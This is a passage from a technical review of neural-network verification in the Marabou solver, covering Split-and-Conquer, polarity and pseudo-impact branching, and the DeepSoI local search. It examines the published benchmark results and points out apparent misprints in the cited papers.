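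The direction heuristic and iterative propagation made much less difference. With the direction heuristic, the solver solved four more SAT queries, all on MNIST, and three more UNSAT ones. In a plain search, the order of the phases doesn't affect an UNSAT query, but here the heuristic also changes the repairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the different repairs change which ReLUs the solver splits on later. This explanation is consistent with Reluplex's repair counter, but three queries are too few to test it.

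Iterative propagation alone solved five more UNSAT queries and two fewer SAT ones. With both additions, the solver solved eight more SAT and seven more UNSAT queries than with the best split type alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two techniques complement each other. The combination was slower at first and overtook the direction heuristic alone only after about 500 seconds, so it suits hard queries better than easy ones.

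The full combination solved 41 more queries than Neurify. Neurify averaged 44 seconds on the queries it solved and Marabou averaged 299 seconds, although Marabou's average includes hard queries that Neurify never finished. Neurify also solved more queries on one of the two taxiway networks and on one of the three MNIST networks.

### Up to a thousand workers

Wu and colleagues also ran Split-and-Conquer on a cloud service with 4 to 1,000 workers. They used five UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu, chosen from the hardest that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores. The initial time limit was 5 seconds, and the number of parts per split rose from 4 to 16 as the number of workers increased.

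Running time fell steadily as workers were added, up to more than a hundred. Beyond that the gains shrank, but by then a query took only a few minutes. With up to 16 workers, the cloud version was about as fast as Marabou running on one machine, so distributing the work added little overhead.

These runs used input splitting. Whether ReLU splitting scales as well is still open, and Wu and colleagues left that test to future work. A thousand workers would need about ten levels of splits to give each its own part, and polarity would have to find balanced splits at every level. Workers also don't share what they learn, so two of them can reach the same contradiction separately. A conflict clause could prevent this only if one worker passed it to the other.

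### Polarity against other branching rules

The 2020 results show that splitting on ReLUs beats splitting on inputs for image networks. Every ReLU-splitting run used polarity to choose the ReLU, so the results do not show whether polarity is a good way to choose. A random choice among the first 5% might have done almost as well.

The experiments on binarized networks have the same gap. Amir and colleagues ran 500 robustness queries on a binarized MNIST classifier, with eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Marabou solved 458 with polarity-based splitting and 218 when it split the inputs instead.

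*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) tests polarity inside Marabou against other rules for choosing which ReLU to split, including BaBSR, from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). BaBSR scores each unfixed ReLU by estimating how much a split on it would tighten the bounds, and picks the one with the highest score. Swisa and Katz also train a new rule by reinforcement learning. Its inputs include each ReLU's polarity and BaBSR scores, and it learns from about 5% of the queries which splits lead to small search trees.

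The experiments use two sets of queries, both on ACAS Xu networks. One set covers the four standard safety properties, and the other tests whether small changes to an input can alter a single network's advice. Each run had one processor and a one-hour limit, and the average times count a timeout as an hour.

| Rule | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Average time | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Average time |
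|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Learned rule | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |

Polarity is about as good as BaBSR on the safety properties and slightly better on the robustness queries, though its formula uses only two numbers per ReLU. The learned rule does better than both, but it needs about two hours of training for each set of queries, so it makes sense only when there are many similar queries to solve. Polarity also does far better here than pseudo-impact, which ranks ReLUs by their estimated effect on a local search, although in 2022 Wu and colleagues found pseudo-impact slightly ahead on larger image networks.

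The comparison does not test polarity on the splits that matter most for Split-and-Conquer. In every run, Swisa and Katz used pseudo-impact's strategy for the first three levels of splits and the rule under test only below them. With eight cores, Split-and-Conquer uses polarity at those three levels to create its initial parts. The results therefore support polarity for the deeper splits of a sequential search, although Wu and colleagues designed it for parallel solving.

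Balance can also help on one processor by making the search tree smaller, although the two splits in the 310-second example were equally good there. Suppose ten ReLUs are unfixed, and each split fixes five in each branch, including the one it splits on. Two levels of splits finish the search, and the tree has 4 leaves. If each split instead fixes nine ReLUs in one branch and only one in the other, the tree has 12 leaves, even though each split still fixes ten in total across its two branches.

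Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, measure this kind of balance directly. Near the top of the search tree, their version of Marabou picks ten candidate ReLUs by a score related to polarity and tries out a split on each. After propagating the bounds, it counts the ReLUs that become fixed in each branch, a in one and b in the other, and calculates

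ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine ReLUs in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores 2.3. Marabou looks two splits ahead and combines the scores from the bottom up by the same formula. (The score for picking candidates appears in the paper as max(u/l, l/u), where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input. Both ratios are negative, so the maximum would rank the most lopsided ReLUs highest. The text asks for the most undecided ones, which the minimum would give, so this is probably a misprint.)

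The trial splits can also fix ReLUs permanently. If a neuron's input is positive in both branches of a trial split, it is positive throughout the query, so the neuron is active. A trial split on one ReLU can therefore fix another, whereas iterative propagation fixes a ReLU only by refuting one of its own phases.

Davis and colleagues added lookahead at the top five levels of a search that otherwise used BaBSR. Across six sets of benchmarks, the number of queries solved within 30 minutes rose from 1,192 to 1,228 of 2,355. Almost half of the gain came from a single set of 235 queries about activation patterns, where the number rose from 30 to 47. That result was sensitive to the depth setting, and fell to 36 when they changed the depth from 5 to either 4 or 6. Like iterative propagation, lookahead helps on hard queries. It cut the time for one query from 538 seconds to 66, but lengthened another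 from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. Davis and colleagues did not run polarity alone as a baseline, so it is unknown how much better measuring balance is than estimating it.

### What Marabou 2.0 kept

Split-and-Conquer is still available in Marabou 2.0. According to the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues, it splits by default on inputs when a network has at most ten of them, and on activation functions otherwise. Iterative propagation is also still available as one of seven methods for tightening bounds, but it is not the default and requires an external LP solver.

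In Marabou 2.0's second parallel mode, every worker tries to solve the whole query instead of a part of it, each with a different random seed. The workers take different paths because DeepSoI's local search makes random choices.

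## DeepSoI: local search over activation patterns

Reluplex's repairs can fall into cycles. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues replaced the repairs in 2022 with DeepSoI, a search that adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce this sum of infeasibilities (SoI) to zero. The idea comes from convex optimisation, where a solver can look for a solution to linear constraints by minimising the total distance by which variables lie outside their bounds. In DeepSoI, the linear constraints hold at every step, and the sum measures only the ReLU violations.

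### The error of a single ReLU

Consider an unfixed ReLU with input z and output a. The triangle relaxation allows the output to lie above the ReLU's graph, and the error is

E = min(a − z, a).

The first term, a − z, is the output's height above the active-phase line, and the second, a, is its height above the inactive-phase line. The smaller of the two is the vertical distance from the point (z, a) down to the ReLU graph, so E also equals a − max(z, 0).

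The SoI is the sum of these errors over all unfixed ReLUs. The two-ReLU query from the opening section has x between −1 and 1, a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), and a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8. Its relaxation gave the false solution x = 0, a₁ = a₂ = 0.5. Both errors are 0.5, so the SoI at this point is 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that an assignment solves the original query exactly when it satisfies the relaxation and has an SoI of zero. The relaxation requires a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, so both terms of every error are non-negative, and the sum can only be zero if every error is zero. An error of zero means a = z or a = 0. If a = z, then z ≥ 0 because a ≥ 0, and the ReLU is correctly active. If a = 0, then z ≤ 0 because a ≥ z, and the ReLU is correctly inactive. Conversely, a solution to the original query puts every ReLU on its graph, so every error is zero, and it satisfies the relaxation because the triangle contains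 the graph.

The proof depends on the relaxation because, without the inequality a ≥ z, a ReLU could have an input of 1 and an output of 0, and its error of −1 could cancel a positive error elsewhere. The proof also holds for any relaxation at least as tight as the triangle.

The definition extends to other piecewise-linear functions. For example, if y = max(x₁, x₂), the natural error is min(y − x₁, y − x₂). By 2024, Wu and colleagues had implemented DeepSoI for every piecewise-linear activation function that Marabou supports.

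### One linear cost for each activation pattern

An LP solver cannot minimise the SoI directly, because the minimum of two linear functions is concave rather than linear. A concave function can have many local minima at the corners of the region the relaxation allows.

Choosing a phase for every ReLU removes this difficulty, because each error min(a − z, a) reduces to one of its two terms, a − z for an active ReLU and a for an inactive one. Both terms are linear, so the sum of the errors over all ReLUs is linear, and an LP solver can minimize it over the relaxation. The minimum is the cost of the activation pattern.

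For any assignment, each pattern's linear function is at least as large as the SoI, because each error is the smaller of its two terms, and at least one pattern's function equals the SoI. The lowest value that any pattern's function can reach is therefore the lowest possible SoI. This reduces the hard problem of minimising the SoI to choosing among 2ⁿ patterns, each of which can be minimised with a single LP call.

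Choosing a phase in this way is much weaker than a case split. A split forces the ReLU onto one line and may leave the query with no solution. The cost function leaves the triangle in place and only pulls the solution towards the chosen line, so as long as the relaxation has a solution, every pattern has a cost. That cost is zero exactly when some counterexample has this pattern. The two-ReLU query has four patterns:

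| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Linear function | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (a₁ − x) + (a₂ + x) = a₁ + a₂ | 0.8 |
| active | inactive | (a₁ − x) + a₂ | 0 |
| inactive | active | a₁ + (a₂ + x) | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | a₁ + a₂ | 0.8 |

With both ReLUs active, x cancels out and the cost is a₁ + a₂, which the query requires to be at least 0.8. With the first active and the second inactive, the cost is zero when a₁ = x ≥ 0.8 and a₂ = 0, for example at x = 1. The third pattern likewise reaches zero cost when x ≤ −0.8.

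### Flipping one ReLU at a time

DeepSoI moves through the patterns by changing one phase at a time:

1. Solve the relaxation without a cost function. If it has no solution, return UNSAT. If the solution satisfies the true ReLUs, return SAT.
2. Take the starting pattern from this solution. A ReLU starts as active if its input is zero or more, and as inactive otherwise. Calculate the cost of the pattern.
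3. If the cost is zero, return SAT with the LP solution as the counterexample.
4. Pick an unfixed ReLU at random, flip its phase in the cost function and solve the LP again.
5. Accept the new pattern or reject it and keep the old one. After T rejections in total, return UNKNOWN. Otherwise go back to step 3.

For the two-ReLU query, the relaxation returns x = 0. Both ReLUs then have input zero, so both start as active, with a cost of 0.8. Flipping the second ReLU reduces the cost to zero, and the LP solver can return the counterexample x = 1. Flipping the first leads to x = −1 instead. Either way, the search takes three LP calls and no case split.

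In this example the search could have stopped one call earlier. Many points give a₁ + a₂ = 0.8, including x = 0.8, a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, which is a real counterexample with an SoI of zero. The LP solver may well return this point when it minimises the cost of the first pattern. The published pseudocode tests only the cost, which is 0.8, so the search would continue. Checking each LP solution against the true ReLUs would catch such cases and takes almost no time.

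Step 5 follows the Metropolis rule, a standard way of letting a random search leave a local minimum. If a flip changes the cost from c to c′, the search accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(−β(c′ − c))).

The search always accepts a flip that lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged. It accepts a flip that raises the cost with a probability that depends on β and the size of the increase. Wu and colleagues used β = 10, which gives a probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, for an increase of 0.1 and e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, for an increase of 0.5.

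The right β depends on the scale of the network's internal values. If the weights and biases of one hidden layer are multiplied by ten, and the weights leaving that layer are divided by ten, the network computes the same function. But the errors in that layer become ten times as large, so the search rejects many flips it would otherwise have accepted. Errors of zero stay zero, so rescaling affects only the speed of the search, not the correctness of a SAT answer.

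Each flip needs another LP call, but this takes fairly little computation because only the cost function changes. The previous solution still satisfies all the constraints, so the solver can continue from there. This is the main practical difference from Reluplex's repairs.

### Why DeepSoI sits inside a complete search

Given unlimited time, DeepSoI would find a counterexample if one exists. A series of flips can turn any pattern into any other, and the Metropolis rule accepts every flip with nonzero probability. Since there are finitely many patterns, the probability that the search has visited any particular one approaches 1 as it continues.

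This guarantee is of little use for an UNSAT query. To prove that no counterexample exists, the search would have to visit every pattern and find a positive cost each time. Twenty unfixed ReLUs give 1,048,576 patterns, and a random walk visits many of them repeatedly before it reaches the last. Wu and colleagues have no bound on how long the search takes to converge. Case splitting is far more efficient, because a relaxation that is infeasible after five splits rules out every pattern that agrees with those five choices.

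The opening section also used an UNSAT version of the two-ReLU query, with the conditions a₁ ≥ 0.4 and a₂ ≥ 0.4. The cost is 0.8 if the phases are equal and 0.6 if they differ. Suppose the search starts with both ReLUs active. The first flip lowers the cost to 0.6, but from there both flips raise it back to 0.8, and each is accepted with probability e⁻² (about 0.14). With T = 2, the search will probably return UNKNOWN after five LP calls, whereas a plain search would have split after the first.

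Wu and colleagues therefore run DeepSoI at each state of the generic tree search, in place of the single LP call. A SAT result ends the search, UNSAT closes the branch, and UNKNOWN leads to a case split. The split fixes at least one ReLU in each branch, so the cost functions deeper in the search tree have fewer terms. If every ReLU is eventually fixed, step 1 of DeepSoI decides the branch by itself, so the search remains complete regardless of how the random flips turn out.

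### The ablation on 990 queries

The main experiments used 90 queries for each of 11 networks. Besides the MNIST and TaxiNet networks, Wu and colleagues tested three classifiers for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), with 1,226 to 5,196 ReLUs, and two for German traffic signs (GTSR), with 600 and 2,784 ReLUs. The GTSR queries test whether a limited amount of haze can make a network misclassify a sign. Each run had one thread, 8 GB of memory and an hour of processor time. Gurobi solved the LPs. T was 2 and β was 10, the values that had worked best on a subset of the MNIST queries.

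One baseline is the plain tree search with a single LP call at each state. The other is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which represents the phase of each ReLU by a binary variable and is solved entirely by Gurobi. One of the three DeepSoI configurations uses the same branching rule as the plain search, taken from the 2020 work on Split-and-Conquer. The other two use pseudo-impact, which ranks ReLUs by their effect on the SoI.

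| Configuration | MNIST (270) | TaxiNet (270) | CIFAR10 (270) | GTSR (180) | All (990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | 129 | 219 | 144 | 180 | 673 |
| Plain LP search, 2020 branching rule | 92 | 127 | 65 | 180 | 463 |
| DeepSoI, 2020 branching rule | 136 | 237 | 161 | 179 | 711 |
| DeepSoI, pseudo-impact | 136 | 248 | 166 | 180 | 730 |
| Walksat-style search, pseudo-impact | 132 | 248 | 162 | 180 | 721 |

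(The last column gives the totals that Wu and colleagues print. In four of the five rows they differ by one or two from the sum of the results for the individual networks.)

The configurations in the second and third rows start from the same bounds and split by the same rule, so the 248 additional queries solved are mainly due to the local search. The gain was greatest on a TaxiNet network with 2,048 ReLUs, where the number solved rose from 2 to 70 out of 90. None of the 248 were traffic-sign queries, because almost every configuration solved all of those. DeepSoI was slower than the plain search on these queries, and the version with pseudo-impact took about six times as long on the smaller of the two networks.

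The plain search is a weak baseline, though, since MILP solved 210 more queries. DeepSoI's lead over MILP is smaller, at 38 queries with the 2020 branching rule and 57 with pseudo-impact. On the smallest MNIST network, MILP solved more queries than DeepSoI, 77 to 70. On the deepest CIFAR10 network, which has about ten times as many ReLUs, DeepSoI solved 51 and MILP 30. An off-the-shelf MILP solver is therefore a serious alternative on small networks, while the local search is more useful on large ones.

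The last two rows test the Metropolis rule itself. Walksat is a classic local search for Boolean formulas. The version here always moves to a neighbouring pattern with a lower cost if there is one, and to a random neighbour if it is at a local minimum. To confirm that no neighbour is better, it has to calculate the cost of all of them, which takes one LP call for each unfixed ReLU, whereas the Metropolis rule never needs this check.

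The difference of nine queries between the two methods is small, and some of it could be luck, since both searches make random choices. The appendix lists the Metropolis configuration a second time, with one more query solved on one network and one fewer on another. The total is again 730, so chance probably doesn't account for all nine. The Walksat version also needed much less time for the queries it solved, about 59,000 seconds in total compared with 91,000 for Metropolis, though part of this gap may come from hard queries that only the Metropolis version finished. There is strong evidence for using the SoI as a guide, but little for this particular way of minimising it.

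The choice of target label in the robustness queries made little difference to the ranking of the methods. The main experiments used a random wrong label. Wu and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR10 tests with the wrong label that the network scored highest. Of these 540 queries, the plain search solved 153 and MILP solved 270. DeepSoI solved 294 with the 2020 branching rule and 307 with pseudo-impact.

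### Reluplex, PeregriNN and ERAN

Wu and colleagues also ran Marabou's version of Reluplex on the 990 queries. It solved 263, and none on three of the networks. Much of the gap between Reluplex and DeepSoI must have causes other than the SoI, because the plain LP search, which also lacks the SoI, solved 463.

PeregriNN is closer to DeepSoI, since it also gives the LP solver a cost function meant to steer solutions towards satisfying the exact ReLU constraints. But its function only approximates the violation, so a solution that minimises it may still violate them, whereas an SoI of zero guarantees a real counterexample. On the three MNIST networks, the only ones it could read, PeregriNN solved 64, 31 and 26 of the 90 queries per network, compared with 70, 31 and 35 for DeepSoI with pseudo-impact. On the second network, where both solved 31, PeregriNN took three times as long. Wu and colleagues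 had switched off PeregriNN's initial random sampling to compare only the main procedures. They suggest that the two methods could be combined by using PeregriNN's cost function in the first step of DeepSoI, which otherwise has none.

ERAN, a verifier based on propagating bounds through the network, was among the leading tools in the 2021 verification competition. Its better configuration solved 663 of the 990 queries, 67 fewer than DeepSoI with pseudo-impact. ERAN solved more under short time limits, until the versions with the SoI overtook it at about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSoI spends too long at each search state when the query is easy, and that splitting immediately would be better. With the full hour, ERAN still solved slightly more queries on three of the 11 networks.

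They chose ERAN partly because it runs on CPUs, as Marabou does. The comparison leaves out verifiers that use GPUs, such as α,β-CROWN, so it does not show whether DeepSoI was among the fastest tools of 2022. The local search could in principle run inside those tools, since it needs only a convex relaxation and a solver for that relaxation.

### How long to search before splitting

DeepSoI helps most on SAT queries. A plain LP call can return any solution of the relaxation, however far it is from satisfying the exact ReLU constraints. DeepSoI's cost function guides the search towards solutions that satisfy them, and the search can stop as soon as it finds an activation pattern with a cost of zero, even if most of the ReLUs are still unfixed. On an UNSAT query the cost never reaches zero, so the solver must still close every branch.

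The ablation doesn't separate SAT from UNSAT queries, but a two-thread comparison with ERAN does. Wu and colleagues ran DeepSoI with the two branching rules in parallel, and ran ERAN with two threads. Both solved most of the UNSAT queries quickly, and each solved a few that the other did not. DeepSoI's advantage came from the SAT queries.

The threshold T controls how long the local search runs. If the search rejects half of its flips, T = 2 allows four flips on average before it stops, and T = 6 allows twelve. Wu and colleagues tested six thresholds on 360 queries, half from the smallest MNIST network and half from the smallest TaxiNet network. They fixed the order of the splits in advance so that the flips could not affect which ReLU the solver split on, and they replaced Gurobi with Marabou's own simplex engine.

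| T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average time, UNSAT (s) | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
| Average search states, UNSAT | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

The averages in the last two rows cover the UNSAT queries that all six settings solved. Wu and colleagues count 95 of these, which cannot be right because no setting solved more than 91. The true number is at most 89. Probably only the count is wrong, but we can't confirm that from the table alone.

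More flips helped on SAT queries, as expected. Raising T from 1 to 6 increased the number solved by 15, with small dips at intermediate values, and reduced the number of UNSAT queries solved by only two. More surprisingly, the number of search states on UNSAT queries fell by more than half between T = 1 and T = 4. The order of the splits was fixed, so the flips cannot have led to better splits. Wu and colleagues attribute the reduction to bounds that simplex derives while it minimises the cost.

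For example, suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and a search state requires x + y ≥ 0.2 and x − y ≥ 0.2. Propagating bounds through one inequality at a time narrows y to between −0.8 and 0.8 and x to at least −0.6, then stops. A ReLU with input x could still be in either phase. Adding the two inequalities gives 2x ≥ 0.4, so x is at least 0.2 and the ReLU must be active. Simplex combines equations this way whenever it swaps the roles of two variables. Each new cost function leads it through a different sequence of swaps, which may produce combinations that earlier calls missed. The new bounds follow from the constraints alone, so they hold at this search state and everywhere below it, even if the flip that led to them failed.

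The extra LP calls still increase the time per state, from about 8 milliseconds for T = 1 to 21 for T = 6 (average time divided by average number of states). On UNSAT queries T = 3 was fastest, because it needed less than half as many states as T = 1 and less than twice the time for each. Beyond T = 4 the number of states rose again, which the argument about bounds doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues did not run the same search without reusing bounds, so their explanation is plausible but untested. They used T = 2 with Gurobi in the main experiments. They suggest that solvers like Gurobi would be more useful for verification if they could carry derived bounds from one call to the next.

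### Smaller perturbations than AutoAttack

Adversarial attacks, like verifiers, can find counterexamples. They look for a small change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer, usually by following the gradient of the network's output. They are fast, but they cannot prove that no such change exists. If an attack could find the same counterexamples within seconds, there would be little reason to run a local search inside the verifier.

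To test this, Wu and colleagues compared their solver with AutoAttack, a combination of four attack algorithms. They took 40 correctly classified images for each of the three MNIST networks and looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. AutoAttack searches within a given limit on the change to each pixel, so they ran a binary search between 0 and 0.3 of the pixel's full range to find the smallest limit at which it succeeded, to within 0.001. They then lowered this limit by 2% at a time and had their solver look for a counterexample with the same wrong label. They stopped when the solver proved none existed or had run for 30 minutes.

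In 64 of the 120 cases (53.3%), the solver found a smaller perturbation than AutoAttack had. The reduction averaged 26.3%, with a median of 22% and a maximum of 58%. The average reduction would lower a limit of 0.05 to about 0.037. AutoAttack had therefore considerably overestimated the networks' robustness in these cases.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the older Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the perturbation itself and needs no binary search. Their solver improved on this attack more often, in 85.2% of cases, but the improvements were smaller, with a median of 6% and a maximum of 14%.

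The experiment shows that the solver can find counterexamples that a strong attack misses. It does not show which method is better for a given amount of time, because the solver started from AutoAttack's result and had up to half an hour to improve it. Wu and colleagues also did not report how AutoAttack performs on the SAT queries among the 990. An attack might have found counterexamples within seconds for some of the queries that DeepSoI solved but the plain search did not.

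### Local search since 2022

The value of searching for counterexamples inside a tree search is still in doubt. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which tests its method in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, states that attacks are usually better than branch and bound at finding SAT answers. If a verifier runs an attack first, DeepSoI is worth running only if it helps with the queries that remain.

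Other work supports the idea that such queries exist and that activation patterns are a good place to look for their counterexamples. The attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang et al., 2022) searches over ReLU phases instead of inputs. It collects promising candidates from attacks that need little compute, then searches near them for better patterns. It can change many phases at once, while DeepSoI changes one. Zhang and colleagues tested it on cases that no verifier could prove and that had survived both AutoAttack and a gradient attack with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each. It still found adversarial examples for some of them, and it has since become part of α,β-CROWN. DeepSoI starts from whatever solution the relaxation gives, and Wu and colleagues had suggested looking for better starting patterns and better flips in future work.

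*Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks: Taking a Relaxing Walk* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) describes a related local search that tries to maximise a network's output and visits only patterns that real inputs produce. It takes an input, fixes the phases of all the ReLUs, and uses an LP solver to find the best input with those phases. It then takes a small step across the border into the next linear region and repeats the process. DeepSoI, by contrast, can use LP calls on patterns that no input produces. This may also help it reach a distant counterexample, since the search can pass through impossible patterns on the way.

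Both methods need at least one LP call per move, which becomes slow as networks grow. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks: Going Large with Gradient-Based Algorithms* (2025) replaces the walk's LP calls with gradient steps that take less computation. For DeepSoI, Wu and colleagues proposed including only some of the unfixed ReLUs in the cost function, or using a convex solver that runs on GPUs.

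*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ReLUs exact and gives up linearity instead. It writes each unfixed ReLU with two non-negative numbers p and q, where the output is p, the input is p − q, and the product pq must be zero. In the notation used above, p is a and q is a − z, so min(p, q) is the error that DeepSoI minimises. DeepSoI temporarily allows a positive error while enforcing the query's output condition, whereas E-Globe requires the error to be zero, up to a tiny tolerance, and minimises the margin by which the output satisfies the property. A negative margin gives a counterexample. Because the problem is non-linear, the solver can only solve it locally and may stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

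On 100 CIFAR-10 images, this local solver always returned a valid upper bound on the smallest margin, usually very close to the true value. A standard gradient attack took about 0.002 seconds per image but produced a bound for only 42 images at the larger of two perturbation sizes and 21 at the smaller. Li and colleagues also use the phases of the local solution to choose splits, so the local search guides the tree search, much as in Marabou. They compare their solver with gradient attacks and MILP but not with DeepSoI, so it is still unknown which of the two treatments of the ReLU error finds counterexamples faster.

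## Pseudo-impact branching and the default search in Marabou 2.0

When DeepSoI's local search ends without an answer, the solver must split on a ReLU. To choose one, it can use information from the search that earlier branching rules lacked. Each time the search flipped a ReLU's phase in the cost function, the change in cost gave a rough measure of how much that ReLU affects the sum of infeasibilities (SoI). In 2022, Wu and colleagues turned these measurements into a branching heuristic called pseudo-impact.

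### From cost changes to a score

Every ReLU starts with a pseudo-impact (PI) of zero. When the local search proposes to flip a ReLU, the cost goes from c to c′, and the solver calculates

Δ = |c′ − c|.

It then updates the score of that ReLU:

PI = γ · PI + (1 − γ) · Δ.

The weight on the old score is γ, which is between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues used 0.5, so the new score is the average of the old score and the latest change in cost. The search already calculates the cost before and after each flip to decide whether to accept it, so updating the score needs no extra LP calls. Rejected flips update the score in the same way as accepted ones. At a split, the solver picks the unfixed ReLU with the highest score.

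In the two-ReLU query, with x between −1 and 1 and a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8, the search starts with both ReLUs active and a cost of 0.8. Flipping the second ReLU lowers the cost to zero, so Δ is 0.8 and the ReLU's score becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The solver never uses this score, because a cost of zero means it has found a counterexample.

On a harder query, the search may flip the same ReLU several times at different search states. If the cost changes by 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.6, the score goes from 0 to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.45. The latest change has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter and the first an eighth. Wu and colleagues favour recent changes because these are more likely to be relevant to the current activation pattern.

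The initial zero still has the last eighth of the weight, so a ReLU that the search has flipped only a few times gets too low a score. In the UNSAT version of the query, with a₁ ≥ 0.4 and a₂ ≥ 0.4, for example, every flip changes the cost by 0.2. If the search flips the first ReLU, then the second, then the first again, and stops, the first ReLU's score is 0.15 and the second's is 0.1, although both have the same effect on the cost.

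At first, most ReLUs in a large network have a score of zero. With T = 2, the random search makes about four flips per search state, or about 16 by the time the solver is three splits deep. In a network with 500 unfixed ReLUs, at least 484 would then still have a score of zero, and the solver would choose among the few that the random search had flipped.

The score also depends on the scale of the network's internal values. If rescaling makes the errors in one layer ten times as large, flips in that layer will tend to change the cost more, so the solver will be more likely to split there. Polarity, the balance measure from the 2020 work, would stay the same because both ends of each input range grow by the same factor.

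### The analogy with integer programming

The name "pseudo-impact" comes from pseudo-costs, which solvers for mixed-integer linear programs use to choose splits. Such a solver starts with an LP relaxation, which may give a value of 2.4 to a variable that must be a whole number. It then creates one branch where the variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. Each restriction usually worsens the best achievable objective. The solver records how much worse the objective gets per unit of change in the variable, separately for rounding up and down, and uses these pseudo-costs to predict the effect of later splits on the same variable.

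*Branching Variable Selection Strategies* lists several scores, including a common one that multiplies the two predictions, so a variable scores well only if both branches make progress. Suppose a variable has the value 2.4, and rounding it has worsened the objective by 5 per unit upward and 2 per unit downward. The predictions are 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the score is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

Pseudo-impact also predicts the effect of a split from past observations, but these come from flips in the cost function, so the solver has some data before its first split. However, a flip is much weaker than a split because it leaves the triangle relaxation in place. Pseudo-impact also keeps only one number per ReLU, which does not indicate whether both branches would benefit or which phase to explore first.

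### Why split on the highest score?

Wu and colleagues argue that splitting on a ReLU with a large effect on the SoI should help whether the SoI falls or rises. A fall brings the local search closer to a counterexample, while a rise brings the branch closer to being infeasible, so the solver can close it sooner.

The two-ReLU query with x between −0.5 and 1 shows both effects at once. When the second ReLU is inactive, the cost is zero if the first is active and 0.8 if it is inactive. A split on the first ReLU puts every counterexample in the active branch and leaves the inactive branch with no solution. (DeepSoI would find the counterexample before it needed to split.)

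The argument is weaker for UNSAT queries, where the solver must close both branches. A ReLU with a high score may have one branch that fails quickly and another that is almost as hard as the original query. A split can also be very useful even when flipping the ReLU barely changes the cost. In the UNSAT version of the query, each flip changes the cost by only 0.2, yet a split on either ReLU settles the query.

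The scores are least reliable near the root, where the search has made few flips. Wu and colleagues therefore use a static order while the tree is shallow, for example for the first three levels of splits. They suggest the 2020 rule or BaBSR, from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, neither of which needs any flips. A bad choice also does the most damage near the root, because a root split that helps neither branch doubles all the solver's work. The same mistake ten levels down doubles the work in only a small part of the tree.

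### Pseudo-impact against the 2020 rule

Two of the DeepSoI configurations in the 2022 experiments differed only in their branching rule. The one using pseudo-impact solved 730 of the 990 queries, and the one using the 2020 rule from Split-and-Conquer solved 711. The table gives the results for each network, with 90 queries per network.

| Network | ReLUs | 2020 rule | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
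| MNIST1 | 512 | 66 | 70 |
| MNIST2 | 1,024 | 36 | 31 |
| MNIST3 | 1,536 | 34 | 35 |
| Taxi1 | 688 | 80 | 89 |
| Taxi2 | 2,048 | 70 | 71 |
| Taxi3 | 2,752 | 87 | 88 |
| CIFAR10, base | 1,226 | 69 | 73 |
| CIFAR10, wide | 4,804 | 41 | 42 |
| CIFAR10, deep | 5,196 | 51 | 51 |
| GTSR1 | 600 | 89 | 90 |
| GTSR2 | 2,784 | 90 | 90 |

(The results for the 2020 rule add up to 713, so the true lead may be 17 queries instead of 19.)

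Pseudo-impact solved 11 more queries on the TaxiNet networks and five fewer on MNIST2. Wu and colleagues write that the loss was on MNIST1, but their table shows pseudo-impact solving four more queries there, so the text probably names the wrong network.

Pseudo-impact's advantage comes almost entirely from MNIST1, Taxi1 and the base CIFAR10 network, each the smallest of its family. It gained 17 queries on these three, while its gains and losses on the other eight cancel out. One possible reason is that the search can flip each ReLU more often in a small network, which would make the scores more reliable. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and left to future work how the heuristic affects different types of benchmark.

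Pseudo-impact was also slower on some easy queries. On GTSR1 it solved all 90 queries in 15,238 seconds total, while the 2020 rule solved 89 in 4,900 seconds. The time limit was 3,600 seconds per query, so pseudo-impact took at least 11,638 seconds on the 89 queries that both solved, more than twice as long as the 2020 rule.

Wu and colleagues also ran both rules in parallel, each on its own thread, and solved 742 queries within an hour of wall-clock time. That is 12 more than pseudo-impact alone and 31 more than the 2020 rule alone, so each rule must solve some queries that the other does not. But the parallel version had twice the processor time. ERAN, the competing verifier, solved 673 queries with two threads, up from 663 with one. A fairer test would compare the combination with two copies of the pseudo-impact search using different random choices, but Wu and colleagues did not report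 one.

### Later comparisons inside Marabou

Davis and colleagues compared pseudo-impact with BaBSR in a recent version of Marabou, with four cores and 30 minutes per query. They call pseudo-impact the state-of-the-art heuristic in Marabou, but BaBSR solved slightly more of the 2,355 queries (1,192 to 1,174).

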